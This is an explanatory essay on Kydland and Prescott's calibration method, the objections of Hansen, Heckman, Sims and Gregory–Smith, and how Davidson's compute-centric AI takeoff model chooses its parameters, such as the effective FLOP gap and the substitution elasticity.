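# Kydland–Prescott calibration and its use in AI takeoff simulations

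## How Kydland and Prescott calibrate a model economy

An AI takeoff simulation is a computer model of the passage from AI with large economic effects to AI that can do all cognitive work. In his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures that passage from the point where AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it can do all of them. The equations of such a model need numbers for things such as how much algorithms improve when research spending doubles and how far firms can replace people with machines. A statistician would normally infer these numbers from many past cases, but no economy has yet gone through a full takeoff. Modellers instead take them from economic averages, earlier studies of narrower questions, and their own judgement. Economists call this calibration. It owes its place in macroeconomics to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who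 used it in 1982 to study booms and recessions and shared the 2004 Nobel prize in economics.

A parameter is a fixed number in a model's equations. Several important ones are in the production function, the equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs. A standard choice is the Cobb–Douglas form, Y = A × K^θ × H^(1−θ), where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, factories, offices), H is hours of work, A is the level of technology, and θ is the parameter. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, θ equals capital's share of national income.

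The Cobb–Douglas form also fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to capital. In Cobb–Douglas it equals one, so income shares stay constant however much capital accumulates. When the elasticity is low, the scarce input limits output, and extra machines add little without people to work them.

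A modeller calibrates θ by looking up capital's average share of income and using that value. An econometrician estimates θ by writing down a probability model of the data and inferring the value with a statistical procedure, which also gives a margin of error.

### The computational experiment

Economists can't run laboratory experiments on a whole nation, so Kydland and Prescott (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, propose building a model economy with people in it and computing what those people do. Kydland and Prescott (1996) published the working paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* under the same title, with a nearly identical abstract.

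The experiment starts from a question with a numerical answer, such as how much of some fact a given factor accounts for. Everything else depends on that question, because Kydland and Prescott hold that a model can be judged only relative to it. "All models are necessarily abstractions and therefore false", they write, and with enough data a statistical test will reject any of them.

The researcher then picks a theory that has already given reliable answers to that kind of question. For business cycles, this is the neoclassical growth model, which describes how households save and firms accumulate capital over the long run. The researcher builds the model economy from this theory, with as much detail as the question requires and the computer can handle. Its households may all be identical if differences between them would not affect the answer.

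The researcher next calibrates the model and then runs it. Running it requires the economy's law of motion, which an economist has to compute, whereas a physicist gets it from theory. The economist computes it by finding the rules for working, consuming and investing under which every household does the best it can. The computer then draws random shocks and produces many artificial histories of the economy, each as long as the real record, so that the researcher can see how much the statistics vary by chance alone.

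Kydland and Prescott compare calibrating a model to marking a thermometer. The maker marks 0 at the mercury's level in icy water and 100 at its level in boiling water, relying on the theory that mercury expands roughly linearly between the two. The maker can use the same theory to adjust the marks in Denver or Lima, where water boils at a lower temperature. In his Nobel lecture, *Quantitative Aggregate Theory*, Kydland (2004) applies the idea to economics, arguing that a model should give approximately correct answers to questions whose answers we already know, because otherwise we would have little faith in its other answers.

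This is why Kydland and Prescott insist that calibration is not estimation. Estimation is finding out roughly how big something is, whereas a thermometer maker already knows the temperature of icy water and adjusts the instrument until it agrees. Kydland and Prescott reserve the word "estimate" for the answer to the question they posed at the start. They say that good estimates of key parameters should go into the model, but they object to choosing parameters by how closely the model then tracks the series it is supposed to explain. If the question is how much of the business cycle is due to technology, it makes no sense to pick the values that make technology's share as large as possible. Lars Hansen, James Heckman and Christopher Sims disputed this separation of calibration from estimation in 1996.

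The thermometer analogy depends on theory more than it first appears. A thermometer gives readings between two marks on a single scale. Kydland and Prescott calibrate their model to long-run averages, then use it to measure something different, the size of short-run swings. This works only if the same tastes and technology govern both.

### A worked calibration

The first number comes from Kydland's lecture. If labour receives on average 64% of national income, capital receives the other 36%, so θ is 0.36. The remaining steps need two more averages. This example uses round figures for an economy without growth, with investment at 21% of output and a capital stock worth three years of output.

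Without growth the capital stock stays constant, so investment only replaces what wears out. Depreciation is therefore 0.21 / 3 = 0.07, or 7% of the stock a year. A unit of capital earns 0.36 / 3 = 0.12 before depreciation and 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05 after it, a net return of 5%. This return determines the household's discount factor, the weight it puts on next year's well-being relative to this year's. A household that can earn 5% but keeps its consumption constant must discount the future just enough to cancel the return, so the factor is 1 / 1.05, about 0.95.

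One can then calibrate the taste for leisure, as Mitman does in the textbook chapter *Real business cycles*. Suppose people work a third of their time, stopping when the pay for another hour is worth the leisure they give up for it. With logarithmic preferences, the weight on leisure divided by the weight on consumption then equals labour's share divided by consumption's share, times the ratio of leisure to work: (0.64 / 0.79) × 2 = 1.62. If the two weights sum to one, the weight on leisure is 0.62. Mitman gets 0.6325 from US data.

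So far the calculation has used nothing specific to recessions. The numbers also depend on one another, so an error in one average affects others. With a capital share of 0.40, for example, the net return would rise to 6.3% and the discount factor would fall to 0.94. None of the numbers has a margin of error attached.

Some parameters need more argument. Kydland and Prescott note that American households worked about as many hours in the early 1990s as four decades earlier, although the real wage had risen greatly. They infer that the elasticity of substitution between consumption and leisure is near one. Sometimes a modeller deliberately gets one fact wrong to get another right. Their example is Ayşe İmrohoroğlu's study of monetary arrangements, in which people hold money only as insurance against bad luck at work. With realistic swings in income, her households would have held about half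 the liquid assets that real ones do, so she made the swings larger. Kydland and Prescott find this reasonable for her question.

Economists estimate the size of the shocks from the Solow residual, because long-run averages cannot provide it. The residual is the part of output that measured capital and labour leave unexplained, and economists treat its movements as changes in technology. Mitman reports that, in typical estimates, about 95% of a shock survives into the next quarter and new shocks have a standard deviation of 0.7%. These are ordinary statistical estimates, and the calibrated model cannot run without them.

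### What the model gave for US business cycles

In his lecture, Kydland said the question was what portion of business-cycle fluctuations would have remained if technology shocks had been their only source. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) extends the growth model with households that value leisure, new capital that takes four quarters to build, and firms that hold inventories. When the size of the shocks was taken from Prescott's 1986 measurement of Solow residuals, the variance of the model's output was 55% of that of US postwar output.

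The share of variance attributed to technology shocks depends on how the model treats work. In Kydland and Prescott's 1982 model, all variation in hours comes from people working longer or shorter weeks. In the data, only about a third does, and the rest comes from changes in the number of people at work. In 1985 Gary Hansen built a version in which people work full time or not at all, and his model economy fluctuated as much as the real one. Kydland and Prescott allowed both kinds of adjustment in 1991. Technology shocks accounted for about 90% of the variance when workers could move in and out of employment at no cost, and 70% when a moving cost was calibrated to reproduce the observed split. Kydland and Prescott call their estimate robust and list several extensions that hardly changed it, including wage contracts and life-cycle earnings. But it ranged from 55% to 100% depending on how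 they modelled the labour market, until they used one more fact to settle it.

The model is plainly wrong about the correlation between hours worked and output per hour, which is almost one in the model but about zero in the postwar US data. In *Real Business Cycle Models*, a survey of the field, McCallum (1988) complained of a related mismatch, an excessively strong correlation between productivity and output. Kydland and Prescott call this sort of criticism "misguided" and count the discrepancy in their favour.

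Kydland and Prescott reason that a good technology shock makes each hour more productive and people respond by working more, so hours and productivity rise together. Any other disturbance that draws people into work puts more of them on the same machines, so output per hour falls. An economy with only technology shocks should therefore show a correlation between hours and productivity near one, and an economy with both kinds of shock should show a much lower one. The correlation in the data is zero, which would have contradicted a finding that technology explains nearly everything. They found that it explains 70%, which implies a low correlation.

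A rough calculation supports this defence. With θ at 0.36 and capital fixed in the short run, a 1% rise in hours from a cause other than technology lowers productivity by 0.36%. Suppose a technology shock raises hours and productivity about equally, as it roughly does in Mitman's calibrated version. If technology shocks then account for 70% of output variance and other disturbances for 30%, the correlation between hours and productivity is about −0.2. If the shares are 78% and 22%, it is zero. The defence therefore holds, provided that the missing 30% comes from disturbances that change hours without changing technology. The model contains no such disturbances, but Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum showed that government consumption could be one.

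It is less clear that the defence covers timing. McCallum points out that US productivity tends to be below trend two quarters after a rise in output (a correlation of −0.28), while in the model it tends to be above trend (0.44). He thought the US pattern looked more like the result of firms keeping idle staff through a slump. Later data fit the theory even less well. Mitman calculates that the correlation of labour productivity with output was 0.63 from 1949 to 1984 and −0.29 from 1985 to 2022. The 70% figure, whatever it measures, applies to the earlier period.

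### The 1982 paper against the later doctrine

In the 1994 essay, Kydland and Prescott write that the goal of a computational experiment "is not to try to match correlations". Their founding paper only partly meets that standard. In its abstract, they aim to explain the variances of a set of series, their covariances with output, and the autocovariance of output, and they describe the model as "fitted to quarterly data for the post-war U.S. economy".

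Most of the parameters follow the doctrine. McCallum confirms that their values come from household panels and long-run facts, such as labour's share of income, rather than from a best fit to the quarterly series. But he also says that the 1982 model's extra features were included to help it match the cyclical data. One of them makes people's enjoyment of leisure depend on their past leisure, which lets hours worked vary more.

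The variance of the shocks is a more serious issue, because in the simulations of the Kydland–Prescott model that McCallum tabulates, it is chosen to make the model's output fluctuate as much as US output, with a standard deviation of 1.76% around trend. A model set up this way can be judged on how consumption, investment and hours behave relative to output. It can't be used to measure what share of the business cycle technology explains, because the variance was chosen to make that share 100%.

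That question needs a separate measurement of the shocks, which Prescott supplied in 1986. According to McCallum, the model needs shocks with a standard deviation of 0.0091 to match the variance of US output, and Prescott measured 0.00763. Because the model is linear, output variance scales with the square of the shocks' standard deviation, so the measured shocks would produce about 70 percent of the variance of US output. This agrees with the "near 70 percent" that Kydland and Prescott report for the version that includes past leisure. McCallum also doubted the measurement, because if firms face costs in adjusting their workforce, or run their machines harder in a boom, part of the measured residual does not reflect technology.

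By 1994 Kydland and Prescott had brought their practice closer to their principle. They used the measured variance and returned to the simpler preferences and the lower figure of 55%, although including past leisure brought the model nearer to the data. They wrote that established theory decides which model to use, and that "the model economy that better fits the data is not the one used". *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (Altug 1985) had estimated a very similar model by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Altug's results also supported leaving out past leisure, since she could generate much of the variation in hours without it. She also found that the model left much of the variance of investment in structures and equipment unexplained. Averaging income shares would not have revealed this.

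### Where the authors themselves would stop

The first condition Kydland and Prescott place on calibration concerns the theory used. They say growth theory has proved trustworthy for economies with reasonably stable institutions, but it "fails spectacularly when used to address economic development issues", meaning why some countries grow rich and others do not.

The other condition is accurate measurement. If different plausible values of a parameter give very different answers to the question, the parameter must be "more accurately measured before theory can provide an answer in which we have ...", and running the model more often does not solve the problem.

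Kydland and Prescott applied the same caution in their own field. In 1994, economists were already using models with money in them to evaluate monetary policy. But the estimated cost of inflation depended on whether people held money to make payments or to insure themselves against a bad year, and no one could yet compute a growth model that included the insurance motive. They said they had little confidence in using the existing models to evaluate monetary stabilisation policy, and asked for stronger theory first.

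## What Hansen, Heckman and Sims objected to

The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* printed Kydland and Prescott's essay in its winter 1996 issue alongside two articles criticising it. Lars Hansen and James Heckman wrote one, and Christopher Sims wrote the other. Hansen had developed the generalised method of moments, which economists often use to estimate the parameters of models like Kydland and Prescott's. Heckman worked on data about individual workers, and Sims specialised in the statistics of economic time series. They objected less to the growth model than to how calibrators chose their numbers and reported their results.

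### No shelf of ready-made estimates

*Micro Data and General Equilibrium Models* (Browning, Hansen and Heckman, 1999) explains that calibrators usually take parameter values from long-run averages and from studies of individual households and firms. Long-run averages are enough to set capital's share of income. They are much less informative about how much people dislike risk or how readily people move work from one year to another, so calibrators take those values from microeconomic studies.

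*The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* (Hansen and Heckman, 1996) questions whether a ready supply of such estimates exists. Heckman repeats the complaint in his lecture slides, *Styles of Empirical Research* (2023), which sum up the calibrator's use of data as "go to the shelf for the estimates".

Published estimates of some parameters vary widely. *Calibration as Estimation* (Gregory and Smith, 1987) cites estimates of risk aversion from 0 to 400, depending on the model used. Calibrators typically set risk aversion to 2 and try a few values on either side, according to *Testing Calibrated General Equilibrium Models* (Canova and Ortega, 1996). Two researchers working on the same problem can therefore cite different studies and get different answers.

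Even an estimate that everyone accepts may not mean the same thing in another model. Hansen and Heckman's example is a 1955 result by Hendrik Houthakker. In his model, each factory needs fixed amounts of labour and machinery per unit of output and can't replace one with the other, but these amounts differ between factories. When wages rise, the factories that use the most labour become unprofitable and close, so production as a whole uses less labour relative to capital. Houthakker showed that if factories' requirements follow a particular distribution, the economy's production function is Cobb–Douglas. A careful study of individual factories would find an elasticity of substitution of zero, while the growth model would need a value of one.

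Labour supply raises a similar difficulty. Critics of the early business-cycle models said that people in the models changed their hours far more readily than people in microeconomic studies. Heckman replied in 1984 that this criticism somewhat missed the point, because both the models and the studies left out people moving in and out of work, which accounted for more of the variation in hours. Using the studies' estimate in the models would not have fixed that omission.

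Kydland and Prescott borrowed numbers across fields because doing so forces economists who study recessions, taxes and labour markets to use consistent assumptions about the same people. They also thought that the way a feature enters a model typically doesn't matter as long as the aggregate quantities and elasticities match, but they report a case where it did. Suppose an economist takes data from İmrohoroğlu's model economy, where money serves only as insurance, and uses them to calibrate a model in which people hold money only to make payments. The data are perfect and the second model matches them, but its estimate of the cost of inflation is far too low. Kydland and Prescott call this result "surprising and bothersome", and it illustrates Hansen and Heckman's point well.

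Hansen and Heckman were willing to keep calibration, but they wanted calibrators to report routinely how uncertain their parameters are and how much the answer changes with the specification, meaning the choice of equations. They also proposed a division of labour in which calibrated models show which parameters the answer depends on and microeconomists then estimate them. One candidate is the cost of moving in and out of employment, which made a large difference to Kydland and Prescott's estimate of technology's share. Kydland and Prescott made a similar proposal when they called for better measurement of decisive parameters, so the two sides were fairly close on this point.

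### Sims on probability

Sims's objection was more basic. He thought of science as data reduction, which means summarising many observations compactly while losing as little information as possible. Johannes Kepler did this when he replaced Tycho Brahe's long tables of planetary positions with a few ellipses. On this view, a theory is good if it is simple and fits the data closely.

Economists have short records and can't rerun history, so several theories usually survive, whereas Kepler had plenty of data and few serious rivals to his ellipses. In *Macroeconomics and Methodology*, Sims (1996) argues that a field in this position needs probabilistic reasoning, especially when its conclusions guide decisions that cannot be delayed. A central bank, for example, has to set an interest rate whether or not economists agree on a model, so it needs to know how much weight each model deserves. Sims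 concedes that economists had legitimate reasons to be dissatisfied with what specialist econometricians prescribed. But he thinks those who gave up formal inference went in mutually inconsistent directions and could not continue that way in the long run.

Kydland and Prescott's essay already contained an answer to such objections. They argue that because every model is false, a statistical rejection proves little, and that a model should be judged in light of the question it is used to answer. They decline to debate the legitimacy of their methods because such debates "serve to define schools" and rarely produce agreement. In their account, economists test a theory by using it, adding a feature that earlier experiments left out and checking whether the answer changes. Perhaps the ultimate test is whether the economy behaves as the theory predicted under a given policy.

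This is a good answer to anyone who wants to test whether a model is literally true. Even the economist Martin Eichenbaum, a critic of calibration, agreed that such tests are not useful. He writes in *Some comments on the role of econometrics in economic theory* that nobody needs high-powered econometrics to learn that models are false, and that economists need to know where a model does well and where it does badly.

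It does not answer Sims, though, because data reduction never required a true theory. Kepler's ellipses are also false, because the planets pull on one another, but we can still measure how far the planets stray from them. Judging a model by the question it addresses also doesn't help when two models give different answers to the same question. Eichenbaum points out that one can start from any answer and work backwards to a model that gives it. Kydland and Prescott would use established theory to choose between the two models, which works as long as economists agree on what is established. Hansen and Heckman add that models which fit the same observations equally well can make different predictions about a change in policy.

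The answer also doesn't address the demand for margins of error. A calibrated parameter is computed from a limited sample of data, and another sample would have given a different number, whether or not the model is true. Kydland and Prescott's many artificial histories don't supply this margin of error, because the parameters are the same in every history and only the random shocks vary.

Eichenbaum worked out how this omission affects Kydland and Prescott's best-known result, that technology accounts for 70% of the business cycle. This share is the variance of output in the model divided by the variance of output in the data. Both variances are uncertain, and Eichenbaum found that the share could also be 5% or 200%.

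A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty about the shocks' standard deviation alone can change the share. With thirty years of quarterly data, the standard error of that standard deviation is about 6.5% of its value, if the shocks are independent and normally distributed. The share varies with the square of the standard deviation, so two standard errors either way take a central figure of 70% down to 53% or up to 89%. The rest of Eichenbaum's range has to come from the other parameters and from the measured variance of US output.

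### A thousand histories of an artificial economy

Nine years before the symposium, Allan Gregory and Gregor Smith asked whether calibration would find the right parameters if the model were true. No one knows the true parameters of a real economy, so they built an artificial one and tested imaginary calibrators on it.

Their economy has one representative consumer, whose consumption grows each quarter at one of three rates. Persistence measures how strongly this quarter's growth predicts next quarter's, with zero meaning not at all. Risk aversion measures how much the consumer dislikes swings in consumption. These two parameters and a discount factor determine the price of a safe bond that pays out one quarter later.

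Gregory and Smith set persistence at 0.2 and risk aversion at 4, and generated 1,000 histories of bond prices, each 100 quarters long. Their imaginary calibrator knew everything about this economy except risk aversion. For each history, the calibrator tried risk aversion values from 0 to 16 and kept the one whose simulated bond prices had the variance closest to the history's.

With persistence set correctly, this works well. The average answer is almost exactly 4, and 95% of answers lie between 3.3 and 5.0. With histories of 500 quarters, the range narrows to between 3.7 and 4.4.

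Gregory and Smith then had the calibrator set persistence at 0.1 instead of 0.2. The answers now centred on about 8, twice the true value. With longer histories, the answers clustered more tightly around that wrong value.

This happens because, in the model, bond prices move only when people revise their expectations of growth. People revise their expectations more when growth is more persistent, and a given revision moves the price more when they are more averse to risk. The standard deviation of the bond price is therefore nearly proportional to persistence times risk aversion. In the true economy that product is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A calibrator who believes that persistence is 0.1 can reproduce that product only by setting risk aversion to 8. The simulated prices then match the data as well as before, so the calibrator can't detect the error from the fit.

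The bias in estimated risk aversion depends on the proportional size of the error in persistence. When true persistence was 0.8 and the calibrator assumed 0.9, the same reasoning gives a risk aversion of about 3.6, and Gregory and Smith found only a slight underestimate. In the other economy, an error of the same absolute size, 0.1, made the estimate badly wrong.

A calibrator can also choose the wrong fact to match. In this economy, the autocorrelation of bond prices, meaning the correlation between one quarter's price and the next, equals persistence and does not depend on risk aversion. A calibrator who tried to set risk aversion by matching it could get any value from 0 to 16. Economists say that this fact does not identify risk aversion. Gregory and Smith stress that calibration picks a value anyway.

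The generalised method of moments did better in this respect. It estimates risk aversion as the value at which the errors in the bond-pricing equation average zero, and it doesn't need a value for persistence. Its estimates were centred on the true value, but they were imprecise with only 100 quarters of data.

Kydland and Prescott could reply that they reject choosing parameters to match the series under study, but that defence fits their 1994 essay better than their 1982 paper. According to Robert Lucas, they set the last free parameters in the 1982 paper by matching variances and covariances. The defence also doesn't make the final answer reliable, because errors in a calibrated model's inputs cause errors in its output even when the model has no free parameters. Gregory and Smith's result comes from one very simple economy, but it favoured the calibrator, who had the right equations and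 only one unknown.

They recommended working out on paper, where possible, which facts can identify which parameters. They also wanted calibrators to estimate the parameters that drive the shocks and to show how the results change under other settings. They warned that a close match between model and data may not be compelling evidence for the model.

### How practice changed

One response was to keep calibration but replace single values with ranges. Canova and Ortega describe a method in which the researcher chooses a range for each parameter, such as 0 to 20 for risk aversion, and uses published estimates to decide how likely each value is. The computer then repeatedly draws a full set of parameters at random and runs the model. The resulting spread of answers reflects how much the published studies disagree.

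Others estimated the parameters outright. In 1994, Craig Burnside and Eichenbaum used the generalised method of moments and got values close to those calibrators were already using, but with a margin of error for each. So calibrators had often picked reasonable numbers, and the harm came from treating them as exact.

Bayesian estimation later became a standard approach. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that seem plausible before looking at the macroeconomic data, and often bases it on the same microeconomic studies that a calibrator would use. The data then shift weight towards the values that make those data more likely, producing the posterior, a distribution that shows how much uncertainty remains. Calibration is the extreme case in which the prior puts all its weight on one value, so no data can change it. *The Econometrics of DSGE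 Models* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2009) and *Estimation and Evaluation of DSGE Models* (Schorfheide, 2011) review the large literature on estimating dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.

Bayesian methods provide the probabilities Sims wanted, but they can't correct a prior based on a study that measured something else. Researchers also still fix some parameters and estimate the rest, so they still face the problem Gregory and Smith described. Fixing one parameter can shift the estimates of the others and make them look more precise. Iskrev's *What to expect when you're calibrating* shows how to measure these effects.

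Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt acknowledge that macroeconomic data can't distinguish between many models with different policy implications, and they look to microeconomic data and institutional facts to do so. Wang (2024) still teaches calibration as a complement to estimation in his lecture notes, *Quantitative Macroeconomics*, and cites Hansen and Heckman in support.

### Three questions for a calibrated model

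Citing a published study shows where a parameter's value came from, but not whether it carries over to the new model. To judge that, one has to compare what the study measured with what the parameter does in the new equations. This is easiest for an average such as labour's share of income, if the model defines income as the statisticians do. It is harder for elasticities because the right value depends on whether the equation describes one firm or a whole economy, as Houthakker's factories show.

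Varying one parameter at a time carries some of the uncertainty in the parameters into the result, but it can miss combinations that matter. In Gregory and Smith's economy, the variance of bond prices depended on a product of two parameters, so a modeller would have to vary both together to see the full spread. Uncertainty about the equations needs separate treatment, because draws from one model can't show what another model would have produced.

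One test of a model is whether it reproduces facts that nobody used to calibrate it. Lucas advised economists to subject a model to shocks whose actual effects they already know fairly well, and to trust it more as it passes more such tests. The results depend heavily on which facts economists choose. Eichenbaum found that a simple business-cycle model did very well on the short list of variances that its builders usually checked. It did badly on how the variation in output divides between slow and fast movements, because it had almost no mechanism for spreading a shock's effect over time.

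## How Davidson's takeoff model gets its numbers

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long takeoff will last, meaning the time AI takes to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if firms would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson estimated that the AI of 2023 was below 1%. He calculates the length of takeoff with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote the code, ran the simulations and published an adjustable version online with *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

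### The loop

The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, meaning the biggest computation anyone has used to produce an AI system:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Software measures how efficiently algorithms use each operation, compared with the algorithms of 2020. It doubles if researchers find a way to get the same result with half as many operations. Effective compute is the product of the three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110%. With continuous compounding, it grows tenfold, or by one order of magnitude (OOM), about every two years.

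Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. On Davidson's best guesses, it would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and 10^32 to train AI that can do 20% of them. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the two, which here is 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude. Davidson interpolates to estimate the requirements for shares between 20% and 100%.

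Automation then speeds up the growth of effective compute. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and each combines capital, labour and effective compute. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move at once to tasks that AI can't yet do. Research speeds up, so chips and algorithms improve faster. Output also rises, which leaves more money for chips. Together, these make the next training run larger, so AI can do more tasks.

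The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simplified version of the model to show when this feedback starts to matter. Research input is L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks AI has automated. If C grows at 100% a year, AI adds 100 × f percentage points to the annual growth of research input. At f = 0.25 that is 25 points, as much as Davidson expects from rising human investment in software research. With bottlenecks, f has to be somewhat higher for AI to add this much.

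### Where the parameters come from

Davidson fits two important numbers to history. He assumes that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles efficiency r times, and he finds r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the *Takeoff speeds report* gives growth rates of 28% a year for efficiency and 5.4% for cumulative spending, so r is 5.2. The result depends on the period chosen, and for hardware more broadly, the same division gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018.

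The data on software are much weaker. Davidson compares a 52% yearly gain in efficiency on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with 20% yearly growth in computer-vision research, and gets an r of about 2.5. He then halves it to 1.25, following Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra argued that researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would make slower progress towards a kind of AI that nobody has built.

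Halving r matters a lot because progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Suppose AIs do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling also more than doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so the next doubling arrives sooner and progress accelerates until returns worsen, whereas progress slows if r is below 1. The ImageNet figure is far above 1, and Davidson's is only a little above it. He has no measurement to show that half is the right correction.

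Davidson takes other numbers from industries that once grew quickly. He expects governments and companies to "wake up" to AI's economic potential and then expand investment about as fast as they can. To guess how fast chip production could grow, he drew annual ranges from the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC (15–30%), munitions output in the Second World War (20–30%) and the time it takes to build a chip factory (10–25%), then averaged the midpoints to get 22%. For hardware research he chose 17%, partly because American defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962 and Nvidia's research spending grew at 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. He calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Munitions are an imperfect guide, for instance, because wartime governments could refit existing factories, which won't work for cutting-edge chips.

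Davidson also based the 10^36 FLOP requirement on Cotra's work. She used comparisons with biological systems, including the human brain, and trends in machine learning to reach a median estimate of 10^35 FLOP for AI that transforms the economy. Davidson raised this by a factor of ten because doing every cognitive task is harder.

Davidson set other parameters by his own judgement. He places the wake-up at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, which he equates with about $3 trillion a year. He also had to judge how wide the effective FLOP gap is and how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest.

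### The bottleneck formula

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and output Y depends on all of them:

Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here y is the output of one task. The parameter ρ, which is negative in this model, sets how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), and as ρ approaches zero the equation becomes Cobb–Douglas.

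At first people do everything and produce one unit of each task, so Y = 1. AI then automates a share x. The workers spread themselves over the remaining tasks and produce 1/(1−x) units of each. If AI merely matches that on its own tasks, Y is also 1/(1−x), so automating half of all tasks doubles output. If AI can produce unlimited amounts, y^ρ falls to zero on the automated tasks, because ρ is negative, and only the human tasks still count in the average:

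Y = [(1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1−x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

This is the most automation can achieve while people still do the other tasks. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which makes the exponent 3.

| ρ | Elasticity | Maximum rise in output, half of tasks automated | Maximum rise, three quarters automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 8 times | 64 times |
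| −0.25 | 0.8 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

A moderate disagreement about the elasticity therefore grows very large as automation proceeds. Davidson describes his evidence on the elasticity as only weakly relevant. In the full model, a fixed share of tasks also requires machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and hardware research by about 100.

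### The dispute over the effective FLOP gap

When Davidson wrote, nobody had trained either of the two systems that define the gap, so he had to infer its size from other comparisons. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes several of these comparisons.

One estimate uses differences between domains. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT language models on a set of benchmarks and projected that they would master the easiest with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson lowers this gap to 3 orders of magnitude because newer training methods use compute better, then adds 2 because real jobs vary more than language tests do.

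Another estimate is based on progress within one domain, such as the board game Go. The best player in the world is about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs, would cover the range.

Davidson also estimates the gap from brain size. He takes studies of brain volume to suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add roughly 110 points. If a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, this suggests a gap of 2 OOMs.

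He adjusts these figures, adds others, and gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5. "Horizon length" in the table is roughly how long a system must work on a task before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved the system.

| Evidence | Size of gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between domains | more than 3, best guess 5 | 4 |
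| Progress within one domain | more than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | best guess 3 | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | best guess 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

He also takes into account that AI that can do 20% of tasks must be harder to train than the AI of the time and easier to train than AI that can do everything. His overall guess is 4 OOMs, though he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8.

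An invited reviewer, probably David Schneider-Joseph, objected to this in unsigned comments titled *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer asked Davidson to include Hans Moravec's picture of AI as a rising tide that gradually covers a landscape of human abilities. Davidson included it in the published report and thanked Schneider-Joseph for the point.

In that picture, the height of the land represents how hard a task is for AI, and the gap is the distance from the lowest useful land to the highest peak. The reviewer argues that progress within one domain doesn't measure this distance, because AI had already passed the best humans at some tasks and barely started on others. The range of skill in Go may be much narrower than the range of difficulty across the economy. The Go range can also be too wide, because it includes amateurs whom nobody would pay to play.

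The reviewer also objects to the averaging. The brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale and ignore that some tasks are far harder for AI than others, relative to people. They can therefore give only a lower bound on the gap. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least 5, the conclusion is that it is at least 5, not the average, 3.5.

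Davidson concedes much of this in the published report, which is the closest thing to a reply. He says that results from one domain underestimate the gap, and he calls the brain comparisons low-end estimates. He also raises several of the figures before using them. For example, the human-brain comparison came out at about 1 OOM after he allowed for smaller differences in IQ and training data, but he lists it in the table as 2 to 3. The size of these corrections is a guess, however, and his final figure still depends partly on a weighted average.

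The reviewer's complaint about averaging lower bounds matters more than the one about the evidence on progress within one domain, which the reviewer most disliked. The weighted average of the five numerical rows is roughly 4.2, counting "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. Dropping the row on progress within one domain only lowers it to 4.0, whereas taking the largest lower bound instead of the average gives more than 5. The reviewer is right to object to averaging, because a low lower bound is no evidence against a wide gap. Davidson still says that a gap much above 5 feels in tension with how IQ scales with brain size. His point about partial automation is a better reason for a smaller gap. If firms find it hard to hand over part of a job, AI may become widely useful only shortly before it can do the whole job.

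### What the model gives

Davidson first estimates the length of takeoff by hand, leaving out automation. After the wake-up, developers can quickly cross about 1 OOM of the gap by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. They cross the other 3 OOMs at about 0.4 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts about 8 years. At that speed, each extra OOM in the gap adds two and a half years, and accepting the reviewer's objection would change the estimate by roughly that much.

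The Full Takeoff Model treats human investment in more detail, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Automation then shortens it to about 5.

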